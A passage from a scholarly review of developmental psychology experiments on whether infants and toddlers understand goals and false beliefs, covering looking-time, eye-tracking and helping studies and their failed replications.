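where E[U(other)] is how well the helper expects the other agent to do as a result, C is the cost of the action, and α measures how much the helper cares. A positive α makes someone a helper and a negative one makes them a hinderer. An observer sees only the action and has to infer α. If the puppet likes the bear and the onlooker knows it, lifting the barrier in front of the bear is good evidence that α is positive. If the onlooker doesn't know, both barriers offer the same expected benefit, so lifting either one reveals nothing about α. The same is true if the puppet has no preference between the toys. The model therefore predicts a preference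 in the first condition and none in the other two, as Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues found.

The simpler explanations of the hill experiment don't work here, because neither onlooker moved together with the puppet and both did the same thing to a barrier. But infants only needed to track who had been present, and therefore who was knowledgeable or ignorant. They did not have to attribute a false belief to anyone. Later studies have asked whether toddlers make allowances for a helper who acts on a false belief.

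A 2023 experiment used infants' preferences between two characters to infer what they thought a third was trying to do. A bear tried to open one of two boxes, each containing a different toy, and two rabbits took turns helping it. The bear then grasped the toy inside. After the toys had switched places, one rabbit opened the original box and the other opened the box that now held the toy the bear had grasped. Fifteen-month-olds reached for the rabbit that gave the bear access to that toy, while eight-month-olds reached for the one that opened the original box. Infants of about eight months have trouble understanding that someone opens a box to get what is inside, so the younger group apparently thought the bear wanted the box open and preferred the rabbit that opened it. The bear never reacted to either rabbit, so the infants could not have based their choices on whether it seemed pleased.

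These experiments are better evidence than the hill experiment that infants' evaluations depend on goals, because they change what the helper's action means while keeping its movements the same. But they build on a preference for helpers that independent laboratories can't reliably reproduce in its simplest form. Most used small samples and were run by Hamlin's laboratory or people who trained there, and no multi-lab project has repeated any of them.

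### Newborns

If a preference for helpers is inborn, it might show up in babies too young to have seen much help. In 2025, Alessandra Geraci, Luca Surian and colleagues, again including Hamlin, reported tests of newborns about five days old. Newborns can't reach for a puppet, so the researchers showed them pairs of simple films and recorded which film the babies watched longer. The babies looked longer at a shape helping another up a slope than at a shape pushing another down, and longer at one shape approaching another than at one moving away.

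This supports only the conclusion that the newborns could tell the films apart and found one more attractive. They did not choose between a helper and a hinderer afterwards, so they may have liked the event without forming an opinion of the characters. It is also hard to explain why babies would attend more to a kind scene at five days old but show no preference for the kind character at six months. Either the two measures depend on different things, or the newborn result, which comes from a single team, needs a replication as large as that of the hill experiment.

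## Looking-time tests of false belief

To judge the onlookers who lifted barriers, Hamlin's ten-month-olds only had to tell a knowledgeable puppet from an ignorant one. A test of false belief needs a person whose mistaken belief makes her act differently than she would if she knew the facts or was simply ignorant of them.

### The watermelon slice in two boxes

In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) made a nonverbal version of the story of Maxi's chocolate. Each infant faced a stage with a yellow box and a green box. A woman opened doors in the back wall, played with a toy slice of watermelon and put it in the green box. In the next two trials, she reached into the green box again. The infant then saw one of four events, after which the woman reached into one of the boxes and kept her hand there. The researchers timed how long the infant continued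 to look.

There were 56 infants, seven for each combination of event and reach:

| Event before the test | Toy is in | She thinks it is in | Infants' looking if she reached into green | Infants' looking if she reached into yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She watched the yellow box slide towards the green one and back | Green | Green | Shorter | Longer |
| She watched the toy move to the yellow box | Yellow | Yellow | Longer | Shorter |
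| The toy moved to the yellow box while she couldn't see | Yellow | Green | Shorter | Longer |
| She watched the toy move to the yellow box, but not when it moved back | Green | Yellow | Longer | Shorter |

The article shows the looking times in a graph but doesn't give the numbers. Powell and colleagues estimated from the graph that the difference was about 1.4 standard deviations. In every row, infants looked reliably longer when the woman reached into the box that she did not believe held the toy.

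Only in the two false-belief rows is the toy somewhere other than where the woman believes it is. The last row is the most informative, because the toy was in the green box and her hand had gone there in all three earlier trials, yet infants looked longer when it went there again. So they were not just expecting her to repeat her earlier action or to reach for the toy's actual location. The row with the sliding box also rules out the possibility that infants expect her to reach for whatever she last watched.

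With only seven infants per group, one or two long looks can noticeably shift a group's average. Onishi and Baillargeon excluded another 14 infants, four of them for looking times more than three standard deviations from the mean of their condition. The effect is also suspiciously large compared with the average of 0.29 in the meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues, although that average is based on differences within infants and so isn't directly comparable.

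### Simpler explanations of the same looks

Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman responded in the same year with two explanations that don't involve beliefs. The first is that infants may associate a person, an object and a place when they see them together, and look longer at a new combination. The second is that infants may use a rule about behavior, that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Both explain all four rows, because the box where the woman last saw the toy is always the box where she thinks it is.

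The rule requires more of an infant than it seems to. Onishi and Baillargeon point out that an infant who uses it must distinguish what she sees from what the woman sees, remember what the woman has seen, and base her prediction on that. The infant would still not need to understand that the woman has beliefs about the world that may be wrong.

Infants might also expect ignorant people to make mistakes. If the woman missed the toy's last move, they would expect her to pick the wrong box, and with only two boxes, that is also the box where she believes the toy is. This would explain the false-belief rows, and the true-belief rows require only that infants expect someone who knows where the toy is to reach for it.

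Cecilia Heyes proposed the simplest account in 2014, that infants respond to how new the colors, shapes and movements on the stage are compared with what they have seen or remember. Visual novelty alone fits only the two rows in which the woman thinks the toy is in the green box, since a reach into the yellow box was new. In the other two rows, infants looked longer at the familiar reach, so the account also has to appeal to memory. For example, if the woman's disappearance and return made infants forget the toy's last move, they would remember the toy as being where she had last seen it and expect her to go there, without considering her mind.

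Direct evidence for such forgetting is scarce. *Eighteen-month-olds' memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* found that 18-month-olds' susceptibility to interference and distraction was not associated with where they looked in a false-belief film. But only 7 of the 22 infants looked first to the place that fit the actor's false belief, so there were few successes for forgetting to explain.

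### Mistakes about what a thing is

Perner and Ruffman also argued that psychologists trust the preschool test only because four-year-olds pass it in many different situations. Baillargeon and her colleagues therefore looked for situations in which the person had never seen the object go into its hiding place.

Song and Baillargeon (2008) showed 14.5-month-old infants a woman who always chose a doll with blue pigtails over a stuffed skunk. While she was away, someone put each toy in its own box. Blue hair stuck out from under the lid of the skunk's box, and the doll's box was plain. Infants looked longer when she reached for the plain box, as though they expected the hair to fool her. They might also have done this if they had simply associated the woman with blue hair. But that association can't explain why, when she had watched the toys being hidden, infants looked longer if she reached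 for the box with the hair.

Scott and Baillargeon (2009), in *Which Penguin Is This?*, tested whether 18-month-olds understand a more complicated mistake. A woman had two toy penguins that looked the same when whole. One was solid. The other came apart, and she always hid a key inside it before putting it together. In the test, a gloved hand assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent cover, then put the solid one under an opaque cover. If the woman had not seen this, she should mistake the visible penguin for the solid one and conclude that the two-piece penguin she wanted was under the opaque cover.

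| What the woman had seen | Infants | She reached for the two-piece penguin | She reached for the solid penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the assembly | 14 | 25.5 s | 18.8 s |
| Not the assembly (repeat experiment) | 14 | 28.8 s | 18.4 s |
| The assembly | 14 | 15.4 s | 21.0 s |
| Not the assembly, and she never had a key | 14 | 13.2 s | 15.2 s |
| Not the assembly, and both covers were alike | 16 | 21.9 s | 23.2 s |
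| The assembly, and both covers were alike | 12 | 12.6 s | 21.6 s |

The woman never saw the two-piece penguin go under a cover, so the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it doesn't clearly predict what she will do. Infants expected her to take a whole penguin when she had watched the hand assemble it, so they weren't simply expecting her to avoid whole penguins.

The condition with identical covers tests whether infants expect ignorance to lead to error. The woman could not know which penguin was where, so infants with this expectation should have looked longer when she chose correctly, but on average they did not. The result also counts against Henry Wellman's suggestion that infants are surprised when an ignorant person reaches for the right place without hesitating, because the woman reached just as confidently in this condition. However, the argument rests on a null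 result from 16 infants, 10 of whom did look longer at the correct choice. The comparison with the false-belief groups was significant, but not by much (p = 0.026).

It is also a lot of reasoning to expect of an 18-month-old. Jason Low and Katheryn Edwards showed both scenarios to adults, who could follow the watermelon but found the penguins confusing. The adults thought it made sense for the woman to reach first for the penguin she could see, the reach that supposedly surprised infants. According to Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, Baillargeon and her co-authors replied that the new penguins looked like containers with lids, whereas the original pieces were more like two halves of a grapefruit. That might explain the difference, but the result would then depend on a detail of the toy that has little to do with beliefs.

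Telling someone that an object has moved should also correct her belief about where it is, even if she didn't see the move. In an experiment by Song, Onishi, Baillargeon and Cynthia Fisher (2008), a woman hid a ball in a box and left, and a second woman moved it to a cup. When the first woman returned, the second said either "The ball is in the cup!" or "I like the cup!" The 18-month-olds looked longer at a reach into the box after hearing "The ball is in the cup!", and longer at a reach into the cup after hearing "I like the cup!" A rule that people search where they last saw an object can't explain this difference, but adding a rule that people search where others say it is could.

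Baillargeon and her colleagues consider it simpler to credit infants with one concept of belief than with a separate rule for every experiment. Critics answer in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* that simplicity can mean fewer concepts as well as fewer rules, so one could equally prefer to credit infants with several rules about behavior and no concept of belief. If the positive results are reliable, their variety makes it unlikely that a single rule explains them all.

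### What infants learned from a blindfold

Atsushi Senju and colleagues (2011) varied what 18-month-olds knew about seeing through a blindfold, but gave them all the same test. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes the experiment, in which one group wore an opaque blindfold and another wore a trick blindfold that looked identical but was transparent. Both groups then watched a puppet hide an object in a box. An actor put on the same kind of blindfold, and the puppet took the object away.

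Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected the actor to act on a false belief about where the object was, but infants who had worn the trick blindfold did not. Both groups saw the same thing on the screen, so the difference can't be explained by the novelty of the colors and movements or by a rule that people with covered eyes make mistakes. Heyes recommended testing her account with experiments of this kind, in which infants have to draw on their own experience.

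This is good evidence that infants can use their own experience to work out whether someone else can see, but it is weaker evidence that they understand beliefs. An infant who has worked out that the actor couldn't see can still apply the rule that people look for a thing where they last saw it, without understanding beliefs. The study also measured where infants looked before the actor moved, and other laboratories have had trouble reproducing results with this type of film.

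### A stranger and a toy crane

If infants attribute beliefs, they should attribute them to the person who formed them. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois tested this in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* with a close copy of the watermelon experiment. The infants, about 16 months old, first saw two women wave at them. One of the women then put a toy cup in the green box and watched it move to the yellow one. The cup stayed there for 50 infants, while for 54 others it went back to the green box after she had closed the doors. At test, the other woman, who had seen none of this, reached into a box.

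Infants should have had no expectation about where the second woman would search. Yet they looked longer when her reach conflicted with the first woman's belief than when it fit, both when that belief was true (13.8 versus 9.0 seconds) and when it was false (17.9 versus 13.0 seconds). When asked to predict where the second woman would search, 30 adults and 40 four-year-olds split almost evenly between the boxes.

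This result is a problem for the rich reading and for some of the lean ones. If infants had linked a particular woman with the toy and the box, they should have found either reach by the other woman new. A rule that people search where they last saw a thing doesn't apply to someone who never saw it go anywhere, unless infants ignore who is searching. The result fits Heyes's account more easily. It might also mean that infants work out a belief but fail to attach it to a particular person. Thirteen-month-olds don't carry a goal over from one actor to another in this way, so infants seem to do something different with goals than they do in the belief task.

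Heyes also recommended replacing the person with an object. Burnside and colleagues used a toy crane, and 16-month-olds showed the same looking pattern as with a woman. Adults did not think the crane had beliefs. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest that the original pattern may have nothing to do with beliefs, but they allow that infants might attribute beliefs too widely. This second explanation is plausible, because infants attribute goals to boxes and circles, and the crane displayed some of the cues that lead them to do so.

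### When the effect did not appear

Powell and colleagues wanted to measure how individual infants differ in understanding beliefs, but first tried to reproduce the basic effect. They tested 43 infants aged 17 to 20 months. A woman put a toy tomato in one of two boxes and closed a curtain, and the tomato slid into the other box. She then came back and reached into one of the boxes. Each infant saw her reach once into the box where she had left the tomato and once into the box where it now was.

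Infants who understood the woman's false belief should have looked longer when she reached to where the tomato really was. They looked for 18.3 seconds when she reached there and 21.0 seconds when she reached to the other place, but the difference was not reliable. The sample gave at least a 96% chance of detecting an effect as large as those in two earlier studies.

Powell and colleagues then asked Onishi and Baillargeon for advice. They replaced the curtain with doors, to make it clearer that the woman couldn't see, and had a visible second experimenter move the tomato, so that infants would not think the woman expected it to move by itself. Almost a quarter of the trials in the first version had hit the 30-second limit, so they raised the limit to 60 seconds. The 79 infants in the new version looked for 16.5 seconds when the woman reached to where the tomato really was and 18.1 seconds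 when she reached to where she believed it was. In the first test trials alone, which are closer to the original design, they looked for 17.4 and 17.6 seconds.

Powell and colleagues think infants of this age track whether someone is aware of a change but don't reliably predict what a mistaken person will do. They ran no true-belief condition, so the evidence that infants expect a well-informed person to reach for the toy comes from other studies, including several by Poulin-Dubois and Jessica Yott. Powell and colleagues also cite a 2007 study of 13-month-olds by Luca Surian and colleagues as fitting this pattern, but Scott and Baillargeon treat the same study as the earliest evidence that infants understand false beliefs.

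Tracking awareness could also explain a result from much younger infants. *Longer looking to agent with false belief* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) found that seven-month-olds, but not six-month-olds, looked longer at a character with a false belief about a ball's location than at one with a true belief. The mistaken character also did not know where the ball was, and the infants did not have to predict what it would do.

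### Whether changes in procedure explain the failures

Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate (2018), in *Interpreting failed replications of early false-belief findings*, counted more than 30 published reports of false-belief understanding in children aged 6 to 36 months, using 11 methods. They argued that the failed looking-time replications had made important changes to the procedure. In some, the early trials may not have taught infants what the woman they were watching wanted. In others, infants did several tasks, which could interfere with each other, or the test trials may have run too long.

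Most of this doesn't apply to Powell and colleagues' second attempt. The looking task was the first that infants did on their first visit, and a trial ended when the infant looked away. The early trials differed from the original ones because the woman put the tomato into both boxes, but a successful 2010 study by Birgit Träuble and colleagues also alternated between boxes. There was also a good reason for the change, because in the original experiment, when the toy moved to the yellow box without the woman seeing, the reach that fit her belief was also the only reach infants had seen her make.

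The lack of a true-belief condition is a more serious weakness. If infants hadn't understood that the woman wanted the tomato, they would have looked equally long at both reaches for that reason alone. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that the condition would have been a useful check.

In a study of two-year-olds by Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018), every test film lasted a fixed time and ended with a still picture shown for 20 seconds. When Baillargeon and colleagues counted only the first 10 of those seconds, 19 of 26 children looked longer at the action that went against the agent's false belief. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues replied that nobody had specified this cut-off in advance. At 10 seconds, more than half the children had not yet looked away for two seconds, so a standard trial would not have ended there. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues also applied the cut-off to the true-belief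 condition, where children looked about equally long at both actions (13.04 and 13.00 seconds). On this analysis, the children would have understood a mistaken agent better than a well-informed one, which is hard to reconcile with the rich reading.

I don't find the procedural reply convincing as a general explanation, though it may be right about particular studies. Nobody had predicted which early trials would work. The count of 30 reports is also less impressive than it looks. Of 15 publications that tested false belief with violation of expectation, 11 came from Baillargeon and her former students. She and her co-authors often cite a 2012 study by Yott and Poulin-Dubois as a strict replication, but infants in that study did the belief task only after being trained to expect that an object would never be where they had last seen it. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues conclude only that the original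 findings might be false positives, and that being first doesn't make them more credible than the failures.

Films make it easier for laboratories to run exactly the same test. Yuile, Baillargeon and colleagues, in *ToMcat*, a conference poster from 2020, describe a filmed version in which a cat goes away when a bell rings and its toy changes place. Children between 18 and 28 months looked longer when the cat went to the toy's real location. The researchers then preregistered a replication and added a true-belief condition, but the poster reports only the first few children. The false-belief results are close to the opposite of Powell and colleagues':

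| False-belief test | Children | Agent went to the believed place | Agent went to the real place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and colleagues, curtain | 43 | 21.0 s | 18.3 s |
| Powell and colleagues, doors | 79 | 18.1 s | 16.5 s |
| Yuile and colleagues, first experiment | 24 | 8.0 s | 14.3 s |
| Yuile and colleagues, preregistered replication | 9 | 8.3 s | 14.6 s |

In the true-belief condition, four of five children looked longer when the cat went to the toy's old place, which fits with their expecting the cat to go to the toy. Five children are too few to show much, and the oldest children in the study were more than a year older than the infants Onishi and Baillargeon tested. Yuile and colleagues planned to have other laboratories show the film to children too. The multi-lab project ManyBabies 2 also planned to test looking time, but it began with tests of where toddlers look before an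 agent acts.

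## Eye-tracking tests of what toddlers predict

If toddlers know that a woman is mistaken, then before she moves they should look to the place where she will search. An experiment published in 2007 made this test of false belief popular. Researchers have since used versions of it with adults, apes and monkeys. The blindfold experiment by Senju and colleagues also used a version of it.

### Two windows and a missing ball

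Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action anticipation through attribution of false belief by 2-year-olds*, showed 25-month-olds films of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box below each. In the practice films, she watched a bear puppet put a ball into one of the boxes and leave. The windows then lit up, a chime sounded, and she reached through the window above the ball. The ball was on the left in the first practice film and on the right in the second. In the test film, the windows lit up and the chime sounded as before, but she didn't reach.

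There were two versions of the test. In both, a phone rang and the woman turned away, and the puppet took the ball off the screen before she turned back. The versions differed in whether she had seen the ball change boxes:

| | She saw the move | She missed the move |
|---|---|---|
| While she watches | The ball goes into the left box, then the right | The ball goes into the left box |
| While she is turned away | The puppet takes the ball away | The puppet moves the ball to the right box, then takes it away |
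| Where she thinks the ball is | Right | Left |
| Where the ball last was | Right | Right |
| Where the ball first was | Left | Left |
| Where she last reached | Right | Right |

A child who always looks at the ball's last place, at its first place or at the window the woman last used will be wrong in one of the versions. To be right in both, the child has to take into account what the woman saw. (The rule that people search where they last saw a thing also works in both, as it does in the looking-time studies.)

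Having the puppet take the ball away makes the test easier for young children, who find it hard to ignore where an object really is. Wimmer and Perner had already found that children did better on the story of Maxi's chocolate when the chocolate disappeared than when it moved to a new place. Removing the ball also matters because some children may expect ignorant people to make mistakes. If the ball were in one of the boxes, these children would look at the other one, but when both boxes are empty, their expectation favors neither.

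Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and analyzed the 20 who had looked to the correct window in the second practice film and to either window in the test. Seventeen of them looked first to the window that fit the woman's false belief. Children looking at random would do this well about once in 800 experiments. Southgate and colleagues concluded that two-year-olds can predict an action that depends on a false belief.

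### The original films, fourteen years later

Victoria Southgate and Gergely Csibra later joined a team that repeated the experiment with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. The team preregistered its methods and described the study in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021). They used the original films but replaced the ringing phone with a bell in case toddlers no longer recognized the ringtone.

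The researchers excluded 70 children, mostly for looking away at important moments. Of the other 90 children, 49 looked to the correct side in the second practice film, and only 22 of those did so in the test. They did no better than chance in either version of the test, with 15 of 31 correct when the woman had seen the ball move and 7 of 18 correct when she had missed it.

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already failed twice to find the effect with their own films. They showed only the version in which the woman does not see the move, because that version is closest to the standard false-belief task.

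| Study | Children tested | Children analyzed | First look fit her false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues | 36 | 20 | 17 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, first experiment | 48 | 20 | 7 |
| Schuwerk and colleagues, second experiment | 78 | 17 | 6 |
| Kampis and colleagues | 160 | 49 | 22 |

Across the three replications, 35 of 86 children (41%) looked first to the correct side. In Schuwerk and colleagues' second experiment, children also looked longer at the wrong window than at the correct one (721 versus 255 milliseconds). The wrong window was above the last box the ball had been in, so the children may simply have been looking where they last saw it.

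Schuwerk and colleagues also tested 115 adults and analyzed data from 54, of whom 36 looked first to the correct window. This is more than expected by chance, but other laboratories have had trouble finding the effect even in adults.

### Children who make no prediction

In the practice films, the woman watches the ball go into a box and then reaches for it, so she has no false belief. Yet only 54% of the children in Copenhagen and Budapest looked to the correct side, about what guessing would produce. In Schuwerk and colleagues' second experiment, 51 of 78 children failed to look to the correct window in time. The researchers had planned to analyze at least 50 children, but stopped early when they realized they would have to test about 230 to get that many.

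A child who makes no prediction when the woman knows where the ball is can't show whether they understand that she is mistaken. But excluding children who fail the practice works only if the others pass by predicting. If children look at a random window when both light up, about half will pass by luck and be included in the analysis. In the original study, 20 of the 31 children with usable data passed. If all 31 were guessing, 20 or more would pass about one time in thirteen. Kampis and colleagues accept that the original rule may not have selected children who were predicting, and that the selected children may have succeeded in the test by chance.

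A stricter practice rule didn't help either. In their first experiment, Schuwerk and colleagues showed each child three sets of films, with two practice films in each. Six children looked to the correct window in the second practice film of every set, so they were the most likely to have understood what the woman wanted. Five of the six looked to the wrong window in the false-belief test.

It is unclear why so many children fail the practice. Nobody asks them to predict anything, and they may find the puppet more interesting than the woman. Kampis and colleagues excluded 34% of their children for inattention, compared with 6% in the original study, and suggest that films that held toddlers' attention in 2006 may no longer do so. Schuwerk and colleagues lit the windows for two seconds instead of one, which may have made it harder for children to learn when to expect a reach. But their first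 experiment, which used different timing, had similar problems, and so did other laboratories that used the original films.

People may also predict where someone will search without looking there themselves. In 2016, Wang and Leslie compared the usual test, in which the object is removed, with one in which it stays in the other box. When the object was gone, 19 of 27 children aged about three looked first to the correct side, as did 28 of 44 adults. When it stayed, neither group looked reliably to the correct side. Adults can work out where a mistaken person will search, so something other than that prediction must have influenced where they looked.

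Telling children what the character wants might make the task clearer. According to Schuwerk and colleagues, the only looking test of this kind that had produced robust results by 2018 was Clements and Perner's, in which an experimenter tells a story about a mouse looking for cheese. But that test works with children from about three, and the original study found no such effect in younger ones. Narration is also not enough by itself. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief* lists three failed replications of the 2007 study, one of which tested whether adding narration would restore the effect.

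### The same children at two, three and four

Researchers can also deal with unreliable looks by collecting more of them. In 2017, Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds twelve false-belief cartoons each instead of one, six of each version. In the cartoons, a mouse runs through a Y-shaped tunnel and hides in a box at one of the two exits. Another animal, which is looking for the mouse, follows it into the tunnel, and the eye-tracker records which exit the child looks at. On average, both age groups looked to the correct exit 54% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance.

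Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, showed the same cartoons to 185 children, testing 173 of them at 27 months, 142 at 36 months and 71 at 52 months. They scored each child on where they looked first and where they looked longer, and a child looking at random would score 50%:

| Age | Practice | Animal saw the mouse change boxes | Animal missed it | Both false-belief versions |
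|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 71% | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| 36 months | 69% | 57% | 43% | 50% |
| 52 months | 70% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The children did well in the practice trials, so they were following the story. But they performed reliably above chance in one false-belief version and reliably below chance in the other.

This is what one would expect if children look at the last place they saw the mouse go. That exit is correct when the animal saw the mouse change boxes and wrong when it didn't. What the animal had seen made almost no difference to where the children looked. The 27-month-olds scored 42% in the second version, which means they favored the mouse's last exit 58% of the time, compared with 60% in the first version. At 36 and 52 months, children favored the last exit equally often in both versions.

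Kaltefleiter and colleagues suggest that the second version may be too hard, because the child has to remember the mouse's first box while watching it move to another. If so, older children should have done better, but scores didn't reliably improve between two and four years. The 52-month-olds also took two verbal tests of false belief and averaged 1.35 out of 2. Many of them could say what a mistaken person thinks or where he will search, although the group's eye movements showed no sign of this understanding. So failing the eye-tracking test is poor evidence that a child doesn't understand beliefs.

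Some findings hint that the looks are related to understanding. At 52 months, children who did better when the animal had seen the mouse change boxes also did somewhat better on the verbal tests (a correlation of 0.29), but there was no such relation for the other version. An earlier study found that looks at 18 months predicted answers to verbal false-belief questions at four years, but a later one by Diane Poulin-Dubois and colleagues found no link between early looking and later understanding.

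### ManyBabies 2

The ManyBabies 2 project tried to solve the practice problem with a new film before testing beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, and Zimmer, a co-author, includes the full manuscript in her thesis. Forty-seven laboratories contributed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, after excluding 36% of the toddlers and 13% of the adults tested.

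The study tested whether viewers expect a chaser that knows where its target is to act differently from one that doesn't. It did not test false belief. The researchers reasoned that if a film can't show whether viewers make this simpler distinction, there is little point in using it to study beliefs.

In the practice films, a bear watches a mouse run through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hide in a box at one of the two exits. The bear then enters the tunnel. For four seconds neither animal is visible, and the eye-tracker records where viewers look. The bear comes out on the mouse's side and knocks on its box, and the two animals meet up. Viewers watched this four times, with the mouse's side varying, and then saw two test films:

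- In the knowledge film, the bear watches the mouse go into the first box. It leaves briefly while the mouse stays there, then comes back and watches it move to the second box.
- In the ignorance film, the bear sees the mouse enter the tunnel but goes away before it comes out. It returns only when the mouse is in the second box.

Both films froze after the bear entered the tunnel. The main analysis used only the first test film each person saw, so that seeing one film could not affect responses to the other.

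Unlike the children in Copenhagen and Budapest, these toddlers looked to the correct exit more often than chance during practice, and so did the adults. The researchers take this as evidence that both groups predicted the bear's action from its goal. A simpler possibility for the toddlers is that they were just watching the place where the mouse disappeared, without expecting the bear to come out there. The researchers counted looks at the exits and not at the boxes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because each box is right beside its exit.

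The coefficients of the researchers' statistical models imply the following results for the test:

| Looks to the mouse's side | Bear knew | Bear did not know | Effect of ignorance | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, share of looking time | 58% | 38% | −20 points | Over 1,000 |
| Adults, first looks | 62% | 40% | −22 points | Over 1,000 |
| Toddlers, share of looking time | 56% | 66% | +10 points | 21.2 |
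| Toddlers, first looks | 57% | 69% | +12 points | 2.4 |

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if the films have different effects than if they have the same effect. A value over 1,000 is overwhelming evidence of a difference. The researchers treat 21.2 as strong evidence and 2.4 as too weak to support a conclusion.

The adults did what the researchers had predicted. The toddlers did the opposite, looking more to the mouse's side when the bear could not have known the mouse was there. Neither their age nor their success in practice explained this.

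### Why the toddlers looked the wrong way

Perhaps toddlers didn't understand that the bear was ignorant, or perhaps they did, but their eyes went to where the mouse really was. Either idea explains why they looked to the mouse's side in both films, but not why they did so more in the ignorance film, so some other difference between the films must have mattered.

One difference between the films is that the bear stays away longer in the ignorance film, and the gap between the mouse's first hiding and the test is slightly longer. Toddlers may have had more time to forget the first box, which would leave the second as the obvious place to look. The researchers could have kept the bear away just as long in the knowledge film, but nothing would have happened during the extra time, and viewers might have lost track of the story. They point out that memory improves between 18 and 27 months, so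 if forgetting were the cause, age should have made a difference.

The knowledge film may also have been harder to follow, because the bear leaves and comes back in the middle of the story. While the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about 2.5 times on average, and toddlers only 1.3 times. Toddlers may therefore have missed that the bear was watching. But toddlers who looked back and forth more did not respond differently in the test, which suggests that this was not the main problem.

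Boredom seems a better explanation. In the knowledge film, toddlers saw the bear watch the mouse hide and then follow it for the fifth time. Their looks to the correct exit had already been declining over the four practice films. The ignorance film broke the pattern, which may have revived their interest in the mouse. Both parts of the result make sense if toddlers tend to look where the mouse is and do so less as they get bored. However, the researchers thought of this explanation, like the others, only after seeing the data.

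They also offer a much richer explanation. The chase looks like a friendly game, so toddlers might have understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a sign. If so, the toddlers were watching for the mouse, not the bear. Nothing in the data directly supports this, but researchers could test it by making the animals less friendly.

The researchers had warned before collecting the data that a negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because they designed the films to match a later false-belief test rather than to be as simple as possible. If toddlers had distinguished the knowing bear from the ignorant one, this would have been good evidence that they track what others know. Their failure could mean that they don't, or only that there was too much to follow. Toddlers also may not have realized that the ignorant bear can't see the mouse, because it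 stands in a doorway with its back still visible. The researchers suggest simpler films in which the bear stays on screen throughout and either watches or falls asleep.

The manuscript was under review at *Child Development* in June 2025, and in February 2026 Lancaster University's repository still listed it as a preprint. The German Research Foundation, which funds the project, describes further multi-lab studies in *Is implicit Theory of Mind a robust cognitive phenomenon?* but mentions no results on false belief. A follow-up study is measuring how children react after the bear comes out, including whether their pupils widen.

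The researchers consider the film ready for testing false belief in adults. In the planned version, the bear will see the mouse enter the first box but miss its move to the second, and adults should look to the first box's exit. However, adults in the first study also looked mostly to that exit when the bear had not seen the mouse enter either box. They seem to expect an ignorant bear to go the wrong way. To show that adults are responding to a false belief, the researchers will need to compare the mistaken bear with both an ignorant bear and one that knows where the mouse is.

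## Tests that use infants' helping and infants' own memory

Many toddlers in the eye-tracking tests made no prediction, so their looks showed little about what they understood. Helping tasks avoid this problem because the child only has to watch an adult struggle and decide what to do. *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) introduced the task that Powell and colleagues later repeated with a toy tiger.

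### The caterpillar in the other box

While a man was out of the room, an assistant taught the child to lock and unlock two boxes with a wooden pin. The man then returned, showed the child a toy caterpillar and put it in one of the boxes. In the false-belief condition, he left to fetch his keys. While he was gone, the assistant invited the child to "play a trick" on him, moved the caterpillar to the other box and locked both. In the true-belief condition, he stayed and watched the move, looking away to tie his shoes only when the assistant locked a box. In both conditions, he then tugged at the box where he had put the caterpillar, failed to open it and looked puzzled.

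The man tries to open the empty box in both cases, but for different reasons. If he saw the caterpillar being moved, he knows the box is empty, so he must want it open for some other reason, and the child can help by opening it. If he missed the move, he probably thinks the caterpillar is still inside and wants to get it out, so the child should go to the other box, where the caterpillar is now. A child who does this seems to have used the man's false belief to work out his goal.

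| Age | Went to the toy when he had missed the move | Went to the toy when he had seen the move |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

The two conditions differed reliably at every age. The right-hand column matters most, because a child who simply wanted the caterpillar would go to it whatever the man had seen. The 16-month-olds were close to chance in that condition, and Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that some may have been unable to resist the toy.

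The infants' pointing fits the same account, though few of them pointed. Ten of the 50 infants in the false-belief condition showed the man where the caterpillar was, compared with 4 of 50 in the true-belief condition. Six infants in the true-belief condition pointed to the pin that locked his box, compared with 2 in the false-belief condition.

The study analyzed 100 infants aged 16 and 18 months but excluded another 119. Of the excluded infants, 44 never helped, and 32 helped only when a parent went with them. Including those 32 did not change the results much.

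These findings do not fit well with two common explanations of why infants pass looking tests and then fail verbal ones as three-year-olds. One is that early knowledge of beliefs shows up only in where children look, but in these tests they help on purpose. The other is that responding to an adult's question uses up a young child's mental resources, but Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues point out in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind* that an adult asks the child to help in this task too.

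### A spoon in a box for blocks

The rule that people look for things where they last saw them could also explain the caterpillar results. Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014) therefore designed a task in which the mistaken adult had never seen inside the box (*Eighteen-month-olds understand false beliefs in an unexpected-contents task*).

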